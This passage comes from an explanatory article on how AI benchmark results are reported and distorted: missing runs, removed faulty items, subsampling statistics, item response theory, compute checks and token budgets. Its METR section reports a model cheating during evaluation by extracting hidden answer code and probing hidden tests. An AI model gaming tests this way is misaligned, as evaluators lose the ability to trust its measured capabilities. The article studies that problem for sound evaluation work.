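Such losses can reverse a ranking. For example, a faster model that finishes every item and solves 90% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones would score 64%. It is better than the slower model, but a table would show it 8.5 points behind. Separate scores for easy and hard items, with the number of items in each group, would expose the problem. Comparing the models only on items that both finished would remove the slower model's unfair advantage, but would still reveal little about performance on hard items.

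The worst-case bounds for the slower model are 58% and 78%, and its true score of 62% falls between them. The range is wide because a fifth of the test is missing, and it accurately reflects what a reader knows about the score.

Selecting cases by their outcome can distort a result even more than losing the hard ones. Liu and colleagues withdrew a result of 63 out of 64 (98.4%) from an earlier study in their project. They had taken it as evidence that the influence of a user's details carried through from earlier work to the final report, but the 64 included only cases where the final report already favoured the right version of the user. The full table had 106 cases and the same 63 matches, or 59.4%.

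If the 64 cases were part of that table, as the correction implies, none of the 42 omitted cases was a match. A reader who knew that 42 cases were missing could have calculated that the match rate was between 59.4% and 99.1%, and the true rate would be the lower bound. Only one of the 106 cases showed a reversal, so the correction doesn't mean that agents often changed sides. Most of the other non-matching cases involved an influence that was unclear, absent or present at only one stage.

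Liu and colleagues report missing results more carefully in their main study. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the reports always differed in the expected direction, the average was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.92. However, only 62.7% of the 110 planned pairs of reports gave a clear result. Counting every unclear pair as −1 gives a lower bound of 0.17, and counting every unclear pair as 1 gives an upper bound of 0.92. If the clear results are right, the effect is positive even under the least favourable assumption, but it could be much weaker than 0.83.

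The same paper reports that two people agreed on 192 of 312 items when they checked the automated labels. That denominator is too large, because the researchers got both counts by multiplying the results of a 13-item audit by 24. The records they recovered cover only those 13 items. Agreement on eight of 13 is also 61.5%, but it is far weaker evidence. The paper discloses the scaling, but someone who saw only "192/312" would have no reason to suspect it.

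### Removing faulty items

Some items should be excluded from the denominator. If a coding problem's tests reject a correct repair, failing it shows little about the model. But a tester who removes items after seeing the results can easily remove the ones that make a favoured model look bad.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set of coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents with a human supervisor found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), while experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, and it withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

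The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject correct work. Others check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

The best published score on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105. Removing the broken tasks would remove successes as well as failures. Depending on how many of the 200 it passed, the model's score on the 531 sound tasks could be anywhere from 73% to 100%.

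An earlier audit shows how the choice of items to review can bias a corrected score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Reviewing these problems is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because models would tend to pass those.

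Suppose a model had solved 400 of the 500 problems and failed all 82 faulty ones. Deleting the 82 would raise its score from 80% to 95.7% (400 of 418), while any undeserved successes among the other problems would still count. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of publishing a corrected score, partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

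Epoch AI chose to repair FrontierMath. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before Epoch AI published new scores. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of those are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the private ones, so the usual denominator is 41. A reader checking the arithmetic needs to know which denominator to use, though the difference is trivial. A model that misses one problem scores 97.6% on 41 and 97.7% on 43.

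An old Tier 4 score can't be converted into a new one by changing the denominator. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the old set, or nine of 48 problems. Some of those nine may no longer be in the set, and the model may have correctly answered a problem whose official answer was wrong. If one model scores 19% on the old set and another scores 30% on the corrected set, part or all of the difference may come from the corrections.

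The reliable remedy is to test the older model again on the new set. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a backlist page that reposts Epoch AI's announcements, says that new scores for a selection of models were higher and that the rankings stayed broadly similar. If a rerun is impossible, a reviewer with the old item-level results can at least compare models on the 31 unchanged problems, leaving out any that are public.

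SWE-bench Verified shows how much the selection of problems can change a score. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 selected problems, about double its earlier score on the original SWE-bench. Reviewers had removed problems with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, which may also have made the set easier. Both scores can be correct, but joining them with a line on a graph would wrongly suggest that the model had become twice as good at programming.

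Testers should set the rule for removing items before they see the results, as they should with the rule for missing runs. They should apply it to passed and failed items alike and publish the name of every item removed. Reporting the benchmark's version number also helps, because different sets of problems can share a name. When Epoch AI compared its FrontierMath scores for o3 with OpenAI's, it noted that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch's set had 290.

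### Runs in which the model cheated

A run can finish normally and still have no agreed result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

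GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR published the result under three different rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
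|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh, because it assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats answers the model got by cheating as proof of skill. The two results work like worst-case bounds, and they differ by a factor of more than 20.

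Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that were especially informative. As with hard items that time out, the remaining runs are a poor guide to the missing ones, and the confidence interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models based instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

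Publishing all three results lets readers see how much depends on one scoring decision. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, it would have been following its standard rule, and the number would have looked much like the ones for earlier models. Even that number depends on METR having found the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule.

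## When part of a benchmark can stand for the whole

To save money, a tester might run only 100 of a benchmark's 500 items. Suppose the model solves 70 of them. If readers know nothing about how she picked the 100, they can be sure only that the model's score on all 500 would be between 14% and 94%. If she picked them at random, that score is very probably between 62% and 78%.

### What a random subsample can tell

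The narrower range comes from the standard error, which measures how far a score on a random sample typically falls from the score it estimates. When a model solves a share *p* of *n* items, the standard error is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model answers 70% of 100 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval, about 9 points either way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones, so the 9 points describe the uncertainty about the model's accuracy on that wider class of tasks.

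The score on the benchmark itself is easier to estimate, because only 400 results are missing. If the benchmark has *N* items, the tester multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)) to correct for drawing from a finite set. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction. Here it is √(400/499), or about 0.9, which lowers the standard error to 4.1 points and the margin to 8. If the tester runs all 500 items, the correction reduces the standard error to zero, but a score of 70% still has a margin of 4 points for the wider class of tasks.

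The 8-point margin applies to comparisons with other scores on the same benchmark. A claim about how well the model repairs software in general needs the 9-point margin and assumes that the benchmark's makers chose typical repair tasks.

Subsampling saves much less on small benchmarks than on large ones. To bring the benchmark margin at 70% down to 3 points, a tester needs about 320 items from a 500-item benchmark, but only about 830 of the 12,032 items in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The formula becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. It wrongly gives a margin of zero when there are no failures in 100 items.

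Running more models on the same items doesn't correct an unlucky draw. Ling and colleagues point out that AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so an unusually easy draw raises nearly every score. If different models' results correlate at 0.5 on average, the 100 items in the example would typically shift all the scores together by about 3 points, however many models the tester ran.

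### Comparing two models on the same items

A shift that affects both models' scores distorts a comparison less, because much of it cancels out. Suppose model A solves 70 of the 100 items and model B solves 60. If the two models had been tested on separate random samples, A's 10-point lead would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose that both models answered the same 100 items. A solved 15 that B missed, B solved five that A missed, and they had the same result on the other 80. A paired comparison calculates the standard error from the difference on each item. This gives a margin of about 8.6 points, which narrows the estimate of A's lead to between about 1 and 19 points. Miller calls this improvement "free", but a reader can calculate it only if the report gives each model's result on each item, or at least how strongly the results are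 correlated.

According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing two models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores to 1 or 2 points.

Repeated answers can't replace more questions, however. Some of the uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark contains, and some from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only the second. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard. One answer to each of 100 questions then gives a margin of error of about 10 points for the wider class of tasks, and five answers to each give 6.7. A tester who counted those 500 answers as 500 separate questions would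 report 4.4, which is too small.

Treating related questions as independent is a similar mistake. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller adjusted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The adjustment matters for claims about reading in general. A tester who only wants to estimate the score on all of DROP needs the adjustment when drawing whole passages at random, but not when drawing single questions.

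### Choosing items that represent others

A random draw ignores what earlier tests showed about the items. If the same models always solve items 12 and 340, running both is partly a waste. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, describe several methods that use old results to pick a subset. The simplest is Anchor Points:

1. Run a group of existing models on every item and record the results.
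2. Group the items on which those models behaved similarly.
3. Choose the most central item in each group as its anchor.
4. Run the new model on the anchors only, and weight each result by the size of the group.

Suppose 500 items fall into groups of 250, 150 and 100, each represented by one anchor item. If a new model solves the first and third anchors but fails the second, its estimated score is (250 + 100) / 500, or 70%. Failing the first anchor too would have lowered the estimate by 50 percentage points, so a usable test needs many more anchors.

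Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes each item with numbers. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model solves an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program fits these values to the old results. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a strong model with ability 1 solves it 88% of the time and a weak one with ability −1 solves it 12% of the time. If the discrimination is only 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the answers are almost no evidence of which model is better.

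Fisher information, *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), measures how much an answer helps to estimate a model's ability. For a model with ability 0, it is 1 for the first item and 0.01 for the second. A tester can choose a fixed set of items with high information across many models. An adaptive test instead selects each item based on the model's answers so far. It tends to select items that the model has about an even chance of solving, so a strong model and a weak one may both solve about half of the items they are given. The raw percentage from an adaptive test therefore shouldn't appear in a table of benchmark scores.

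To predict the full score, the tester estimates the model's ability from its answers, then uses the formula to calculate its chance of solving each item it didn't attempt. Suppose a model solves 14 of 20 chosen items and its predicted chance on the other 480 averages 69%. Its predicted score is then (14 + 480 × 0.69) / 500, or 69%. A report should label this score as a prediction, because the model never attempted 96% of the items.

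### How small a gap a subset can rank

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, 2025) tested whether small subsets of a benchmark rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used stored results from 366 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 470 models on three other benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they chose subsets using some of the models and tested those subsets on others. For each subset size, they found the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

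| Benchmark | Items | Smallest gap that the best method could rank with 10 items | Subset size at which random selection was about as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 3 points | 250 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 3.5 points | 250 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 6 points | 250 |
| GPQA | 448 | 6.5 points | 200 |

Choosing items carefully helped most with very small subsets. With 10 MMLU items, a method based on item response theory could rank models 12.5 points apart, while random selection needed a gap of 20 points. By 250 items, random selection was competitive, and every method needed a gap of at most 2 points. The GPQA result means less than it seems to because Yauney and colleagues selected from half of each benchmark at a time, so 200 items were nearly all of the 224 available.

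Many practical comparisons involve similar models. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs differed by 5 points or less on MMLU-Pro, too little for any 25-item subset to rank them reliably. Even with 1,000 items, most methods couldn't reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other. The 80% standard for reliability is also lenient, since it allows one wrong ranking in five.

Anchor Points did best with 10 items and worst with 1,000. With 1,000 anchors on MMLU-Pro, almost half represented only themselves, while a tenth of them represented half of the benchmark.

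### Improving on a random draw

Ling and colleagues found that most random draws give small errors, but a few give very large ones. Their method, BestRand, is designed to avoid the bad draws. To choose 100 items, it first draws 400 at random and runs five inexpensive models on them. It then draws 128 random subsets of 100 from the 400 and keeps the one on which the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on all 400.

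They tested it on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error in percentage points for text and agent benchmarks at two subset sizes. TinyBenchmarks is a method based on item response theory.

| Method | Text, 2% of items | Text, 20% of items | Agent, 2% of items | Agent, 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.37 | 2.11 | 13.32 | 3.65 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 1.73 | 11.94 | 3.14 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 2.26 | 13.10 | 3.80 |
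| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.41 | 12.35 | 7.19 |

BestRand beats a plain random draw, but mostly by less than a point with 20% of the items. The comparison with the other methods is less fair, because they had results from only five earlier models to learn from. When Ling and colleagues gave them results from hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the strongest caught up with BestRand. BestRand's developers ran all these tests, so the results also need independent confirmation.

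BestRand is safe because it uses the five inexpensive models, not the model under test, to choose which draw to keep. If a tester instead drew 128 random subsets of 100 items from a set of 500 and kept the one on which her own model did best, a model with a true score of 70% would typically appear to score about 81%. Every subset would be random, and no one could tell from the subset she kept how she had chosen it.

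In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared two ways of choosing informative items with random selection. The first used the standard Fisher information, calculated from a single best estimate of each item's difficulty. The second averaged the information over the range of difficulties that the data allowed. He used results from 12 models on 29,309 items and measured how well each subset reproduced the models' ranking on all of them. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the results when he ranked the models by their accuracy on the subset:

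| Items | Single estimate | Averaged | Random, in two sets of 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 and 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 and 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.88 and 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.87 and 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 and 0.90 |

Neither criterion reliably beat random selection. The single estimate did especially badly with 200 items or more, probably because an item that is informative at one level of ability can be useless at another. At the strongest model's ability level, 88% of the items provided almost no information by this measure.

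Mandujano Reyes blames the test more than the criteria. He took the reference ranking from the same fitted model that supplied the item values, so almost any reasonable subset could easily recover it. The ranking may also be a poor target, since by his calculation only two of the 66 pairs of models differed clearly in ability. That number is surprisingly low for so many items, and his method may overstate the uncertainty. The study covers only 12 models, several of them from 2023, so it is not strong evidence that item response theory fails, but it is a reason to include a random baseline in every such test.

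### Subsets of safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks are harder to shorten, because well-trained models behave safely on most items. Two teams applied item response theory to them in 2026.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 models on eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The results pointed to three separate traits: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. They repeatedly chose items using three-quarters of the models and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with random items, a fixed test of 25 items per trait had 24% less error for strictness, 15% less for truthfulness and 3% less for caution.

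For three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of items grew. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found larger savings on some benchmarks and none on others. It measured how well a subset ranked ten models that were not used to choose the items, again with 1 as a perfect match. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items reached 0.91 and six random ones reached 0.73, but the difference almost disappeared by about 50 items. On HarmBench, 17 random items did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones (0.92 against 0.90). On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while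 adaptive selection reached 0.82 with 3,000.

Six items can show that one model is probably safer than another, but a safety reviewer may instead need to know how often a model fails, because the decision to release it usually depends on that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured errors in the score itself, so their results are more useful for that decision.

### New models and rare failures

A chosen subset works only if the same items are easy and hard for new models as for the old ones. Both safety teams split their models at random, so the test models came from the same generations as the models used to choose the items. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they haven't shown that the same items will stay informative for future models.

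Bean and colleagues ran a stricter test. They let each method learn from 300 older models, then measured its errors on the 95 newest ones, using a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 items. With about 71 items, random selection was off by 4.2 points on average. A method that combined item response theory with anchors was off by 3.5, but with about 143 items or more it did worse than random selection.

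Their own method, Scales++, doesn't need old results. A language model rates each item on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and the method picks a varied set of items. With about 71 items, it was off by 3.2 points. With 143 or more, it did about as well as random selection. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it beat random selection at all three sizes tested, though the test covered only six models. The team also published the subsets that had worked best for those six, which will probably do somewhat worse on other models.

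When Ling and colleagues chose items using older models and tested newer ones, every method that learned from past results, except BestRand, did worse than random selection. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports a related problem with choosing whole benchmarks from a collection. On the HELM Lite collection, new models were harder to predict than randomly chosen models with every selection method tested.

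Rare failures are a more basic problem. Both safety teams discarded items on which the models' results didn't vary, because such items can't distinguish the models. But a new model might fail an item that every old model handled safely. Random selection can still include such items, though it may miss them. If a model fails five prompts out of 1,000, a random sample of 50 will miss all five 77% of the time.

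Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's time-horizon tests would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Removing those five, about 2% of the total, would barely change the share of tasks solved but would remove all the direct evidence about the longest work. A random fifth of the tasks would include none of the five about a third of the time. Even the full set gives little evidence about these longest tasks, since one success or failure changes their result by 20 percentage points.

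### When a disclosed subset is sound

As when removing faulty items, the tester should set the rule for choosing a subset in advance, including any random seed, and then list the items used and report the sizes of the subset and the full benchmark. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, covers part of this well. It lists the number of questions and repeats for every test in its index. One entry, "CritPt v2 (Hard Subset)", uses 40 of 70 items and runs each five times. Readers can tell from the name that the result is not a score on all 70. A model that solved 12 of the 40 could score anywhere from 17% to 60% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 30.

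The subset must also be large enough to support the claim. A 3-point lead on 100 random items is very weak evidence that one model is better, but a 20-point lead would probably hold up on the full benchmark. Several hundred random items are often enough for ordinary comparisons on a large benchmark, as long as all the models are tested on the same ones.

A report that uses a chosen subset of a benchmark should give the subset's error on models newer than those used to choose it, alongside the error of random subsets of the same size. If the chosen subset's error is no lower, random selection is better because it is simpler, and its margin of error follows from a formula and doesn't depend on new models resembling old ones. Where a chosen subset does help, as in frequent checks during training, occasionally running the full benchmark would show whether the subset still works.

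If only a few items are essential to the claim, the subset should include all of them. A tester with a limited budget could run all five of METR's longest tasks and a random 45 of the other 223, then weight each group's score by its share of the full set. If the model failed all five and solved 36 of the 45, the estimate for the full set would be (5 × 0 + 223 × 0.8) / 228, or 78%. Without the weighting, the score would be 36 out of 50, or 72%.

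## Checking how much compute was spent

A benchmark score can be misleading even if the tester runs every item, because the model may have had too little compute to finish the hard ones. A training run can also get too little compute, and a short calculation is enough to reveal a large cut.

### A rule for training compute

Training a language model takes about six operations (additions or multiplications) per parameter for every token, where a parameter is one of the model's weights. Two of the six go into predicting the next token, because the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. The other four go into working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens,

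operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Suppose a developer reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. If each processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 4,100 processor-hours, or about 64 hours on 64 processors. With a tenth of the tokens, it would need only about 410 processor-hours.

Suppose the bill for the run shows 410 processor-hours. To process all 140 billion tokens in that time, each processor would have had to do 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common training processor, can do at most about 10¹⁵ a second at the 16-bit precision that developers often use for training. On that hardware the claim can't be true, however well the developer tuned the software.

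Smaller cuts are much harder to see, because processors spend a varying part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The example assumes that the H100s run at 40% of their peak speed. A team that reached 50% would need about 3,300 hours for the full run, and one that reached 25% would need about 6,500. A bill for 3,300 hours could therefore mean a complete run on well-tuned software, or a run at 40% of peak that stopped after four-fifths of the tokens. If the run log records speed, a reader can tell which happened by multiplying the speed by the hours to get the number of tokens. At the rate in the example, each processor handles about 9,500 tokens a second.

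### What the estimate misses

A bill can disprove a claim about how much compute went into training if it is too small, but it can't prove the claim even if it is the right size, because the hours may have gone into something else. If a run crashes and loses 1,500 hours of work, for example, those hours still appear on the bill. A developer could also pad the bill deliberately by running useless calculations, though an honest mistake is more likely.

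The estimate also misses a wrong mix of sources and a small dataset repeated many times, as in the run that loaded only 5,000 examples. It can even miss a model of the wrong size, because training 3.5 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens takes the same number of operations as training 7 billion on 140 billion. The reviewer can rule that out by counting the parameters in the checkpoint.

Some training runs need a different formula. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the reviewer should count only those. The usual rule also leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with document length. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its own attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and may then train on only some of them, which takes about six. If it writes 10 billion tokens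 and trains on a quarter of them, the total is 35 billion operations per parameter. Applying the usual rule to all 10 billion tokens would give 60 billion, so a complete run would appear to have been cut by about 40%.

### Evidence from the processors

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to tie processor time to a particular training run. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so it took about 100 times as much compute as the model in the example. The proposal has three parts:

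1. Each processor occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and an inspector repeats parts of it to check that it would have produced those hashes.
3. Someone tracks who owns the processors, so that a developer can't do the work on machines that nobody inspects.

Shavit wanted to catch developers who secretly train a larger model than the rules allow, but the same records could also help detect the opposite, a hidden reduction. If hashes logged throughout the billed hours all match points in the declared run, the hours probably went into that run. This requires processors whose logging the owner can't alter and cooperation from the companies that make them, so it is of little use for checking an ordinary result today.

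Later work, including the protocol by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud and the software by Liu and Sharma, has focused on the second part. Both check the training itself, so they can detect cuts that an estimate based on processor hours would miss.

### How limits lower a test score

UK AISI points out that when models are tested with a fixed token budget, the budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while shorter ones still get a full attempt. It estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

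Token budgets reach the millions partly because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the final conversation has only 200,000 tokens, but the model processes about 10 million in total because it reads the whole conversation each time. A 1-million-token budget would therefore be generous for this agent if only new text counted toward it, but would run out after about 31 steps if everything the model read counted.

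Reasoning effort is a separate setting from the token limit. A model on low effort may have millions of tokens left and still get a problem wrong because it answered too soon. Time limits mainly hurt models that respond slowly, including normally fast models running on a busy server. Turn limits stop an agent after a set number of steps, even if each step was short.

The number of attempts also matters, but less than a simple calculation would suggest. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. The actual gain was only 13 points, presumably because the model kept failing the same tasks. A tester who cuts four attempts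 to one therefore can't calculate the four-attempt score from the one-attempt score.

A reviewer can check whether limits affected a score by counting the failed tasks on which the model hit a limit. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, hits the token cap on 25 and gives a wrong answer on the other 15. Without the cap, and with the same results on the other 75 tasks, it would score between 60% and 85%. If it had hit the cap on only two tasks, the range would be 60% to 62%, and a larger budget would hardly matter. These ranges assume that a larger budget doesn't change how the model works on the tasks it finished. That may not hold, because a model that is told its budget may use fewer tokens to stay within it, and some models do worse when they work for longer.

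### Cyber results with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI used data from two cyber tests to measure how far ordinary budgets understate what models can do. In the first, ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which require finding a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. In the second, five models attempted The Last Ones, which the researchers scored by how many of its 32 steps a model completed. Each model made five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt in the first test and 100 million in the second.

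The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that about 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and that some needed 50 million. If the 8% refers to the 71 tasks, that is about six tasks. These few may matter more to a safety assessment than the rest, because they include tasks that a model seems unable to do until it is given a larger token budget. Successes so close to the 50-million cap also suggest that a higher cap would have produced more.

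The main experiment covered six models and five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Its budgets were far above the usual ones:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget, in tokens | Budget in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million |

The Decoder reports that success on the software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and success on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 22% up to 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of using more tokens varied a lot between benchmarks, so no standard correction can convert a score from a small token budget into the score a larger one would give.

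They also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small budget can therefore hide progress. Suppose an older and a newer model score as follows:

| Tokens per task | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| 10 million | 64% | 78% | 14 points |
| 50 million | 65% | 88% | 23 points |

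Someone who tested both models only at 1 million tokens would conclude that little had changed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budgets.

The study gave models other advantages besides more tokens. In the main experiment, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarised earlier work when a conversation grew too long. In half of the runs, the software also reported whether each answer was right. The cyber tests always reported whether the model had succeeded. Someone who raises only the token cap may see less improvement, especially on problems where a model can't tell whether its answer is correct.

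The researchers used at most 100 tasks from each of the five benchmarks, and only 12 from FrontierMath. They disclose this and warn readers not to compare the scores with published ones. The evidence that budgets matter is still strong, partly because UK AISI had reached a similar conclusion in separate work with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

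### A tight limit for comparability

UK AISI nevertheless uses a budget of only 2.5 million tokens for one of its best-known measurements, each model's time horizon on cyber tasks. That is a twentieth of the 50 million in the capture-the-flag study. UK AISI estimates the time horizon for an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%.

According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, one reason for the cap is that results from older and newer models are easier to compare under the same limit. The other is that without the cap, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Even with it, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which would take a person up to 12 hours.

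This token budget seems reasonable for tracking a trend, and AISI states it with the chart. But the resulting horizon shows what a model can do with relatively few tokens. Someone who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve needs the results at 50 or 100 million tokens.

### Limits that developers got wrong or revised

Developers sometimes misstate the compute limits in their own tests. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on how it tested the model, on 28 May. On 3 June the company changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the part about multi-agent harnesses, the software that runs several copies of a model on one task. For those six days, the card understated how much compute the model was allowed to use. Readers could have taken the result as evidence of efficiency, and anyone who repeated the test with a 1-million-token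 limit might have got a lower score and blamed the model.

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contained a similar error. It listed "max" as the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "high" on 11 June. More effort therefore doesn't always raise a score, and a tester who assumed that the highest setting was best would have understated the model's performance. In both cases, a dated changelog recorded the exact change in wording.

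OpenAI's revision of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench (June–August 2026) was harder to follow. The company built this test from 20 serious security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model succeeds if it can use a flaw to run code of its choice. On 3 September 2026, the launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave Sol's score as 5.5%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that later versions of the page gave 11.5% and that OpenAI was considering changing the score back. The page now lists 5.5% again.

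OpenAI has given two explanations. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol. In a footnote on the launch page, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using the "max" setting wouldn't face, and writes that Sol scored 11.5% at "similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. Both could be partly true if the higher-scoring run used a different reasoning level and also hit fewer limits. But the first explanation implies that 11.5% overstates how well the product on sale performs, and the second implies that 5.5% understates it.

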